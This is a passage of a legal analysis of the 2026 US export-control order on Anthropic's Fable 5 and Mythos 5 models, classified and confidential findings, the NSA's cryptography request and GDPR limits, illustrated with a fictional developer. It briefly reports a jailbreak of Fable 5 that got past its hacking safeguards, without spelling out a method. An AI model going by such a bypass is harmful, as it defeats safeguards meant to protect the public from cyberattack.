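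The White House objected to wider access on security grounds. Quartz, drawing on reports by Bloomberg and CNBC, wrote that Washington had blocked at least some of Anthropic's attempts to widen the programme, and that Anthropic believed it needed Washington's clearance before giving foreign governments access. Nobody has identified a legal order or rule from before June that blocked the expansion. More likely, officials said no and the company complied. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models and had good reason to avoid another.

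On the available evidence, the clearance requirement was therefore Anthropic's own policy in response to a government wish. The company may also have had other reasons for keeping the EU waiting. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher whom Schaefer interviewed, suggested that Anthropic wanted the best outside testers and as few leaks as possible. He thought the British institute had a proven record, while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". Law's account would explain why the UK got access before the EU, which a general American objection to foreign governments would not.

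The Commission could not yet compel access. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it would make sure to get access "if needed" once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, LaCasse reports. Lucilla Sioli, the office's director, told a parliamentary committee on 6 May that talks had not yet produced access, although she also described her office's analysis of the model. That analysis presumably relied on what Anthropic had published or told the office.

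### The letter of 12 June

By June, Anthropic had released two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was on general sale with safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and was available only to selected users.

The dispute began with a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. A trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, showed officials a jailbreak of Fable 5. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic, which was still free to decline, refused. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI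 model disappear* likewise said the administration had first tried to get the company to pause the release.

Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of a copy of the letter, Lutnick told the company to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models. The requirement covered "any destination worldwide" and "any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, explained how to apply for a license and set no end date for the requirement.

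According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any entity not incorporated there. The term covers the Commission, a programmer in Toronto, and a German engineer working in Anthropic's San Francisco office on a temporary visa.

Mayer Brown sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence for specific exports that pose an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick named that risk in the letter, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models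 being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026).

He gave no details of the evidence, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work.

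Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a suit against the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order still allowed to use them. The British institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, also counted as a foreign person.

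The Commission responded that US controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch", but the law professor Théodore Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate move against Europe, though it may have been either a legitimate response to a security concern or a disproportionate one. The order's wording supports him because it treated every foreign country alike. Even so, a European ministry that depended on Fable 5 would have lost access to it.

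### Partial release, withdrawal and ENISA's access

On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the letter, which removed the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The annex named more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A French citizen working for a listed American company could now use Mythos 5, but the French government could not. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained restricted.

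Semafor also reported American concern that Anthropic had earlier given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently a reference to a South Korean telecoms company. If so, even an applicant from an allied country might have had to answer questions about its own business ties before getting a licence.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the company had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

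ENISA waited another ten weeks. On 10 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the agency had access to Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). It also had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. ENISA got Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, whereas access to Mythos took about five months from the first announcement.

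No disclosed export control applied to Mythos 5 during those last ten weeks. The negotiations over secure access may explain the delay, and Anthropic's promise to agree protocols with Washington may have contributed. The Commission has not said whether political pressure or its new powers helped. The Next Web notes that neither side has disclosed which configuration ENISA is testing. A version with more safeguards would show the agency less of what the model can do.

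The arrangement was voluntary. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and there is no sign that the Commission used its power under Article 92 of the AI Act to obtain access. The episode is therefore not an example of a US licence requirement applying to a compulsory EU evaluation.

### The legal objections

The most basic objection to the order is that using a model over the internet does not export it. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that counting a user's exchange with a model as a "release" would stretch the term considerably, because BIS itself interprets it narrowly.

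The government would likely answer that access allows distillation, an argument the same essay considers. A user can send a model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. Access would then slowly transfer the model's abilities. But engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, and the deemed export rule still exempts object code. The distillation argument would be especially weak when applied to a regulator, because an evaluation team needs far fewer answers than someone copying a model, and the developer can limit and record the team's queries.

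The military-intelligence rule names particular countries and users, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreigner. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give a factual basis for fearing foreign military use, but that does not explain why a Danish hospital should need a licence. The letter also did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone develop, produce or use.

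Section 4817 looks better suited to a new technology, but it requires an interagency and public notice process. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). That answer would be easier to defend if the order had relied only on the military-intelligence rule.

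Relying on other statutes would not have made the order much safer legally. The president's emergency economic powers cover services, and the Treasury has used them to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But they have an exception for "informational materials", which might well cover a model's answers, according to the Harvard Law Review.

### The case for the government

Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, considers the legal framework at least "facially plausible". The argument is easiest to make for the weights, which are technology in the ordinary sense and were in the United States. The military-intelligence rule applies to any item subject to the EAR, so it did not matter whether the control list had an enforced entry for them. But a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff and almost none of its customers.

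To apply the order to customers, the government can rely on Rozenshtein's argument that some of the model's answers are themselves technology. If Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers, the only sure way to prevent their export was to cut off the foreign users who might ask for them. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access would need this kind of preventive justification. That justification would depend on how well the filters worked, which the two sides disputed. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", while Anthropic described minor flaws that the government already knew about.

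The order's worldwide reach also makes some sense, because Anthropic could not tell who was behind an account. A ban on Chinese and Russian users alone would have stopped only those who disclosed their nationality, and a military intelligence unit from either country could have signed up from somewhere else, such as Portugal.

This reasoning applies to anonymous customers but not to institutions whose identity is easy to verify. Anthropic knew its own engineers, and it would have known who was testing the model at ENISA or the British institute. Lutnick's second letter removed the requirement for the engineers but kept it for foreign governments. To justify keeping it, he would have needed a more specific reason, such as doubts about how those governments stored test results or who else could see them.

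On this evidence, the objections seem stronger than the defence, at least on access by identified foreign officials. A court might still have been reluctant to overrule the department on national security within days. Anthropic also could not safely ignore a letter threatening prosecution just because its lawyers thought it invalid.

### Questions from Congress and the Legion suit

The four representatives asked Lutnick twelve questions in their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked who had carried out the technical evaluations, whether other models had the same abilities, including open-weight models that anyone could download, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked what criteria the department would apply to licences and whether it planned to send similar letters to other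 developers. A regulator in Brussels would have needed the same information to judge whether a licence application could succeed. The representatives asked for a reply by 26 June.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington to have the order vacated (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). It had built Fable 5 into its product and employed developers working from Canada. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the complaint argued that no export classification covered access to models in the cloud. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that it also accused the government of exceeding the Export Control Reform Act. The company further claimed that the models and their answers were protected informational materials. That argument faces a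 difficulty because the protection belongs to the emergency powers statute, and Lutnick had relied on a different one.

Legion dropped the case by the end of July, after Anthropic had restored access. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said the suit was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case did not settle whether access to a model is an export. The Remote Access Security Act, the bill on that question, passed the House in January 2026 but was still pending when the order came.

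### What the letter would have blocked

If Commerce was right that access is an export, the letter would have barred the AI Office from evaluating Mythos 5 in mid-June without a licence. Moving the evaluation to San Francisco would not have avoided this requirement, because it applied to foreign persons "wherever located".

The Model Report was different because Lutnick's operative sentence covered the Mythos and Fable models but did not mention documents about them. No one can run a model from a description of its architecture, its test scores or an account of the company's security. These documents would have remained under the ordinary export rules, which mostly require no licence for Brussels.

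A cautious lawyer might still have hesitated over disclosing the architecture. If a model is "technology", and technology means information, a sufficiently complete account of how to build the model could count as part of it. This reading is possible but strained, because Lutnick identified the controlled items by their product names, and a company facing criminal penalties is entitled to expect explicit notice if the letter also covers documents about the models.

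Applied to the file of the fictional developer Tamarack, a letter with the June wording would change the position as follows:

| Item | Would the letter require a licence to give it to the Commission? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights and source code | Yes for the weights; arguable for the code | The weights are the core of the model. The code that runs it may be part of it, the training code less clearly |
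| 2. Login for testers | Yes, on Commerce's view of access | The legal basis is doubtful, but ignoring the letter risks prosecution |
| 3. Architecture description | Probably not | It describes the model without supplying it |
| 4. Evaluation results and transcripts | Probably not | They are records of what the model did. The substation attack may need a licence anyway |
| 5 and 6. Security description and incident record | No | They contain neither the model nor access to it |

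In June 2026, no EU authority could compel Anthropic to do what the letter forbade. The AI Act's duties already applied to new models, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August, and ENISA had only an offer from Anthropic. The Model Report on Fable 5 was due when the model went on the European market, before the letter arrived. If Anthropic used the Code's allowance of up to 15 more business days to complete the report, the deadline may have fallen while the controls were in force. Even then, the letter's wording would not have stopped the company from sending the report.

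### If a similar letter came now

No later letter about a particular model appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the public learned of the June letter only when Anthropic announced it. The November rule on remote access concerns chips and does not change BIS's power to send such letters. The government can also get a company to limit a release without sending a letter. In June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because officials had asked it to.

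The Commission can now demand access under Article 92 and fine a company that refuses. If the US sent a new letter, the developer would first have to apply for a licence. It probably could not rely on a licence exception, since Lutnick's demand for an "individually-validated license" seems to rule out exceptions. It would also have to tell the Commission what it had applied for and ask for time. The company would face a delay while the application was pending, and the Commission could prevent a conflict by extending its deadline.

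A refusal would be more serious, but one lawful route might remain. The Commission may appoint independent experts of any nationality, including American citizens, who are not foreign persons. They could test the model in California and report their findings to Brussels. Anthropic shut out its American users in June because it could not check millions of accounts in one evening, but checking five experts' passports would be easy. BIS might object that the Commission was the real recipient of the access because the experts were acting for it. Detailed transcripts could also need their own licences.

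If BIS prohibited that arrangement too, and the Commission insisted on testing the model, the developer could not comply with both. It would probably obey BIS, because its staff could face criminal charges in the United States, and contest the fine in Europe. It could also withdraw the model from the European market, but that would not undo any earlier breach. The Commission could still demand the Model Report and the underlying documents, and the developer could send most of them without violating the letter.

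## Classified findings and confidential work with US agencies

Developers that work with US security agencies learn things they may not be free to share with the AI Office. The legal force of a restriction depends on its source. A person who breaks a secrecy statute can go to prison. A company that breaks a confidentiality agreement risks a lawsuit and the loss of the agency's cooperation, while ignoring an official's request has no direct legal consequence. The difference matters because the EU's Code of Practice allows redactions in a Model Report only where national security laws require them.

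### Classified information

Most American classification rests on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. Officials may classify information on certain subjects, including cryptology and the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security, if they can describe the damage they expect its release to cause. The information must also belong to the US government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control. This condition excludes most of what a developer knows. Tamarack's engineers developed their new architecture with company money, so officials cannot classify it merely because a foreign military wants it.

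Developers usually receive classified material by cooperating with a US agency. The agency may brief cleared employees on a foreign hacking group or give them classified test questions. A transcript that repeats a classified question has the same classification as the question. If the developer runs the test on the agency's behalf, the agency may be able to classify the results too.

The penalties come from statutes, mainly the Espionage Act. The Act makes it a crime to pass national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it, and the maximum sentence for delivering it to a foreign government is life imprisonment or, in some cases, death. Prosecutors must show that the person intended the information to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe it would. A friendly recipient is not a defence, because the Supreme Court held in *Gorin v. United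 States* (1941) that an advantage to any foreign nation was enough, even without injury to the United States.

The US government can share classified information that the company cannot. A 2007 agreement requires the United States and the EU to protect classified information they receive from each other, and it covers the Commission. But the agreement doesn't oblige either side to share anything, and a company cannot use it to send a file on its own initiative. Tamarack could only ask the agency either to declassify the passage or to pass it to Brussels through official channels.

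### Nuclear secrets that nobody has stamped

Information about nuclear weapons is subject to stricter rules. The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, without an official having to review it first.

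The definition also applies whether or not the government owns the data. In 2001 the Energy Department declared parts of a laser enrichment process Restricted Data, although an Australian company, Silex, had developed the process. The definition does not depend on who or what produced the data, either. If Tamarack 3 worked out an undisclosed detail of a warhead in answer to a tester's question, the transcript would be Restricted Data on a literal reading, even though no one at Tamarack had ever held a security clearance.

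Tamarack might not notice the detail, because an employee would have to know the secret already to recognise it. Under the Act, a person who passes on Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will help a foreign nation faces up to ten years in prison, and a person who intends that result faces up to life. An employee would have a good defence if they had no idea what the transcript contained, but not if they sent it after a warning from the Energy Department.

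Courts have hardly tested how far this regime applies to private work. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its writer had pieced together largely from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no appeal court decided whether the government can use the Act to silence people who work out a secret for themselves. The free speech objection would be weaker for a filing with a regulator than for a magazine article, and few companies would want to bring the test case.

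### What developers report about nuclear testing

Anthropic deals with the problem by leaving nuclear tests to the government. The system card, or safety document, that it published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 states that the company does not run its own nuclear evaluations. Since February 2024 it has partnered with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic staff told *Wired* in 2025 that they had put a version of Claude in a top-secret computing environment so that NNSA experts could question it.

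The system card identifies who tested the model and states that the findings shaped its safeguards. It leaves out the questions, the scores, the standard for an acceptable result and any failures. Anthropic could not have published some of this, because the NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance.

OpenAI instead used only unclassified information to build the nuclear evaluations for its o1 model, according to the model's December 2024 system card. The company acknowledged that this limited its view of certain steps in weapons development, so the scores published in the card are for an easier question than the one readers care about.

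Anthropic's arrangement avoids much of the conflict with EU law because the company never possesses the transcripts, so it cannot hand them over, and the Commission's power to request information from a company does not extend to the NNSA. However, neither the company nor the AI Office can check the agency's judgement. If the NNSA reports only that a model is acceptable with certain safeguards, the AI Office cannot tell whether the model passed easily or barely. If the NNSA has not classified the metrics themselves, no statute seems to justify leaving them out of a Model Report.

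### Secrecy orders on patent applications

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can order private inventors to keep their inventions secret, even if they have no connection to the government. The patent office must issue a secrecy order if a defence agency concludes that publishing a patent application would harm national security. Each order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it, and wilful disclosure carries up to two years in prison. In 1978 the computer scientist George Davida received an order for a cipher device. The government withdrew the order after protests.

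A secrecy order could in principle cover a discovery made by an AI model, but only if the developer applied for a patent instead of keeping the discovery as a trade secret. American law requires a human inventor, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), so a discovery that no person conceived would not qualify for a patent. A mathematical result as such does not qualify either, though a practical method for attacking a cipher might. The patent office could probably still impose secrecy on an application that it would later reject.

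Nuclear inventions are again an exception. The Atomic Energy Act requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material to report it to the government within 180 days, unless a patent application describes it.

### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for risks such as hacking and help with weapons. It made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It announced that it would have access to major new models before and after release and would give the companies feedback in close collaboration with its British counterpart. It did not publish the agreements, so outsiders do not know what the companies promised to keep secret.

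The collaboration with Britain shows that a US agency and another government can both test a model. In late 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their findings. But the companies and both agencies had agreed to this, and the arrangement gives no other regulator a right to the same material.

General confidentiality law mostly protects the developer's information from disclosure by the government. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, but it does not stop the company from disclosing its own. Any duty of confidentiality on Tamarack must therefore come from a clause it signed. Such clauses often allow disclosures that the law compels, so whether Tamarack could comply with an EU regulator's demand would depend heavily on whether "law"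 included EU law.

The Code's allowance for existing confidentiality obligations would let Tamarack leave out a CAISI report that it had promised not to share. The allowance covers only reports by outsiders, not the company's own evaluation results. If Tamarack promised an American agency that it would keep its own results secret, it would break its commitments under the Code, and the Commission would have little reason to excuse a conflict that the company had created by signing. Before signing, Tamarack would be sensible to seek a clause that permits disclosure to regulators.

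### The voluntary framework of June 2026

Ten days before Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, President Trump set up a second route for government testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, directed several agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

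Access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". In context, this wording seems meant mainly to reassure developers that officials will not leak or misuse their models. It could also cover promises by developers, such as not to reveal how the NSA tests models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that the parties still had to negotiate the details. The order does not address sharing models or results with other governments.

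The order is addressed to federal agencies and expressly creates no mandatory licensing, so a developer can decline to take part without breaking the law. A developer that takes part may acquire classified information, because agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". If the NSA explained to Tamarack in a classified briefing why its model had crossed the threshold, the Espionage Act would protect that explanation even though the framework is voluntary. Tamarack's own tests of the same abilities would remain unclassified.

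Ropes & Gray warn that foreign developers could also raise national security concerns in their own countries by submitting a model to an American intelligence agency, so a Paris developer might have to ask the French government before joining.

According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the big companies had read it by September, while open-source developers were largely left out. That month, a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to the AI critic Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The administration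 later declined to release key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

If a developer claims that the framework forbids it to disclose a test result, the AI Office has no public text to check the claim against, but it could use Article 91 to ask for the clause. A developer that could show neither a clause nor a classification marking would struggle to prove that any law prohibited disclosure.

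The framework may also be less voluntary in practice than on paper. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. It does not name the models or any legal basis for the decisions.

### The NSA's request on cryptography

The clearest known case of a bare request concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. VandeHei writes that the companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause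 Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises the New York Times story, says the NSA also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to confine further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The NSA also issued its own, sharper notice that day, calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

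Three days later the companies confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. In the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exact timelines. They had also consulted officials closely "on what to disclose and when", but they did not mention any order, law or classification. They did not name any algorithm or announce a pause.

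Reports differ on whether the companies stopped the research. The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026) reports that both companies continued their tests despite the request, whereas VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had paused. The joint statement fits better with continued work, since the companies defended such testing as best practice and agreed that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries.

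They may also have had their own reasons for secrecy. In July, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The December findings do concern cryptography in use, and security researchers commonly withhold such details until users can switch to something safer. The two companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027.

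### Whether a Model Report could leave the capability out

The companies do not have to submit a Model Report on the models behind these findings until they release those models in the EU. The discoveries would then be hard to leave out, because signatories of the Code must always assess the risk of cyber offence, and the evaluation results belong in the report. Either company might even have to mention the discoveries in its next report on a different model, because signatories must also report wider changes in the risk landscape.

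A request from the NSA is not a law, so a signatory could not use it to justify omitting the capability from the report. It could also hardly claim that the capability was secret after announcing it publicly on 5 December. If the NSA's concerns had changed the safeguards or the timing of the release, the report should record that too.

Whether a developer can share the method of attack is a harder question, because export law may restrict it. The US export control list covers systems that defeat or weaken encryption and the technology required to develop them. A working attack on a cipher could meet that description, in which case sending it to Brussels would need a licence or an exception, regardless of what the NSA had asked for. A general statement that a model can find such weaknesses would not, because nobody could build anything from it. An abstract mathematical proof is a less clear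 case, and a developer would want an official export classification before sending it.

The secrecy statutes could apply in two ways. If company researchers join a team that works under the NSA's direction, their results may become work done for the government, which officials can classify. Separately, 18 U.S.C. § 798, part of the Espionage Act, protects classified information about the codes and ciphers of any government. It defines classified information as anything that an agency has specifically designated for restricted distribution on national security grounds, and it does not expressly require that the government own the information. The section might therefore cover a company's own discovery if an agency formally designated it, at least where governments use the cipher, but a request to pause research is not such a designation.

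Even so, the companies have practical reasons to cooperate. The June letter showed that a binding order can follow a refused request, and both companies depend on good relations with the agencies that test their models. A developer might stay silent for these reasons, but EU law would not excuse it. If the AI Office asked about the discoveries and the developer gave an incomplete answer only to please the NSA, the Commission could fine it. The developer should ask the NSA to put any objection in writing and name the law it relies on. If there is no such law, the two governments' demands do not really conflict.

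### Tamarack's file and the use of stand-in tests

In the example file, item 4 is the most likely to contain classified material, because some of the US agency's questions in the hacking evaluation may be secret. The confidentiality agreement does not establish that they are classified, since agencies also use such agreements for unclassified work. Tamarack needs to ask the agency which questions, transcripts and scores it regards as classified. If the model found the flaw used in the substation attack during Tamarack's own test, the transcript is the company's information, but if the test was run for the agency, officials might have grounds to classify it.

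Items 5 and 6 could contain a few classified sentences. The security description might draw on a secret briefing about the methods of foreign spies, and the record of the hospital break-in might repeat an agency's conclusion about who was behind the customer's account. Tamarack can remove these passages and still describe its own defences and the facts of the incident. The weights, source code, architecture description and login contain nothing from the government and are almost certainly unclassified, although a tester who used the login to ask about warheads might receive Restricted Data.

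Tamarack may still be able to report what the classified part of the evaluation was meant to measure. It can build a substitute test from public material, such as an invented substation control program in which its engineers have planted a similar flaw. It then runs Tamarack 3 on this program with the same tools and time limit as in the original evaluation. The new transcript is unclassified, so the AI Office can read it in full and see how the model found the flaw and how much help it needed.

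The stand-in test is useful only if it is about as hard as the original. The agency could run several models on both tests and confirm, in unclassified form, that the same ones did well on each. The agency might refuse, because even that confirmation would reveal something about the secret results. Tamarack should then tell the AI Office that the comparison is missing, since a stand-in that is too easy would make the model look more dangerous than it is, and one that is too hard would make it look less capable.

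Government help matters most in testing models for nuclear risks, because only people who know the secrets can judge which public questions come close to them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and Anthropic have worked together on a filter that detects dangerous nuclear conversations. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs, which Anthropic described to *Wired* as controlled but not classified, and Anthropic's engineers used it to build and test the filter. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the filter was 96 percent accurate in early tests. A developer could share that kind of result with a regulator without revealing the secrets behind the list, but it would need the NNSA's permission to share the list itself.

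## European limits on sending data and documents to outside authorities

European law mainly limits what Tamarack can send to authorities in the United States, while American law mainly affects what it can send to Brussels. The best-known European limit is the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It protects only personal data, which is information relating to an identifiable living person. A French law and a newer EU law also cover business and technical documents that don't mention anyone.

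### Where people appear in the file

Most of Tamarack's file describes a machine, but people can turn up in every item.

| Item | Personal data it may contain | Can Tamarack remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights and source code | Facts about real people that the model memorised in training; programmers' names in the code | Names in the code, easily. Memorised facts, not reliably |
| 2. Login for testers | Testers' names and a log of what they typed | Mostly, by giving testers numbers |
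| 3. Architecture description | Authors' names; strangers' words in any samples of training data | Yes. It can leave the samples out or invent similar ones |
| 4. Evaluation results and transcripts | Testers' names; real people whom the model mentions | Usually, because testers invent most of the prompts |
| 5. Security description | Names of administrators and of the outside reviewer | Yes, by using job titles |
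| 6. Incident record | The Lyon customer's name and conversations; hospital staff and patients | Only in part, because a conversation can identify someone without naming them |

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. If outsiders could extract facts about real people from Tamarack 3 with reasonable effort, sending its weights abroad might also count as sending personal data. California and New York cannot demand weights, so this would matter mainly if a European developer sent its model to a US agency for testing.

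The GDPR applies to Tamarack's Dublin subsidiary because the subsidiary operates in the EU. It can also apply directly to the San Francisco parent if the parent offers the model to people in the EU and itself decides how to use their data. Nationality doesn't matter, so an American student who uses the model in Lisbon has the same protection as her Portuguese neighbours.

### Answering the AI Office

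The GDPR has special rules for a third-country transfer, which means sending personal data to a recipient outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or making it available there. A report from Dublin to Brussels stays inside this area and a report from San Francisco to Brussels enters it, so neither is a third-country transfer. For these reports, Tamarack only has to meet the conditions that apply to any use of personal data.

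One condition is a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Article 6(1)(c) permits any use of personal data that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation, but only if EU or member state law imposes that obligation. The AI Act's duties to report serious incidents and answer the Commission's requests are such obligations.

The Code of Practice is voluntary, so its more detailed promises are not clearly legal obligations. If Tamarack includes someone's words in a Model Report only because the Code calls for a transcript, Tamarack would be wise to rely on Article 6(1)(f) as well. This article covers a company's "legitimate interests" and requires the company to weigh those interests against that person's rights.

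The Lyon incident also involves two kinds of data with extra protection. Under Article 10, a company may handle data about criminal offences only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. The AI Act's reporting duty plausibly authorises Tamarack to tell the AI Office that a customer broke into a hospital. Article 9 protects health data, and Tamarack would struggle to justify attaching patients' records, because the office needs to know that the intruder reached the records and roughly how many there were, but not whose they were.

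This applies data minimisation, the rule in Article 5 that a company may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. The rule limits only what Tamarack can say about people, so it can call the customer "User A" and still supply the attack code, the order of events and the model's answers. It should tell the office that it has the name and will provide it if needed, because the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete answer to a formal request. If the Commission then asks for the name and explains why it needs it, disclosure becomes necessary and Article 6(1)(c) permits it.

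Once the Commission receives the data, it must follow Regulation 2018/1725, the counterpart of the GDPR for EU institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces. According to the regulation's recitals, lawmakers wanted to align the institutions' rules as far as possible with those for public bodies in the member states. The Commission therefore needs its own legal basis and must delete the data when it no longer needs it. If the Commission appointed an expert in Washington to evaluate Tamarack 3 and sent her the Lyon conversations, it would itself be making a third-country transfer and would need a legal ground for it.

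The GDPR therefore affects the wording of a report to the AI Office but hardly ever prevents one. It could prohibit a careless attachment, such as the hospital's patient list or a copy of the whole customer database, but it gives Tamarack no right to leave the incident unreported.

### Two tests for disclosure to American authorities

Before sending a European user's data to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's DIGIT or a US federal agency, a company must find a legal basis for the disclosure in Article 6 of the GDPR, and then a ground in the GDPR's transfer rules for sending the data out of the EEA. California's reporting duty is not a legal obligation under Article 6(1)(c), because it comes from neither EU nor member state law. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) confirm that a foreign authority's request does not by itself justify disclosure.

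Few legal bases fit these disclosures. The guidelines treat consent as usually inappropriate where an authority is exercising its powers, and they rule out performance of a contract. Legitimate interests remain a possible basis in exceptional circumstances. But in an earlier opinion on American law enforcement requests, which the guidelines cite, the EDPB concluded that the individual's rights outweighed a company's interest in avoiding foreign penalties. A company would have a better chance of relying on legitimate interests for a safety report with a few harmless details about users than for a police file on one suspect.

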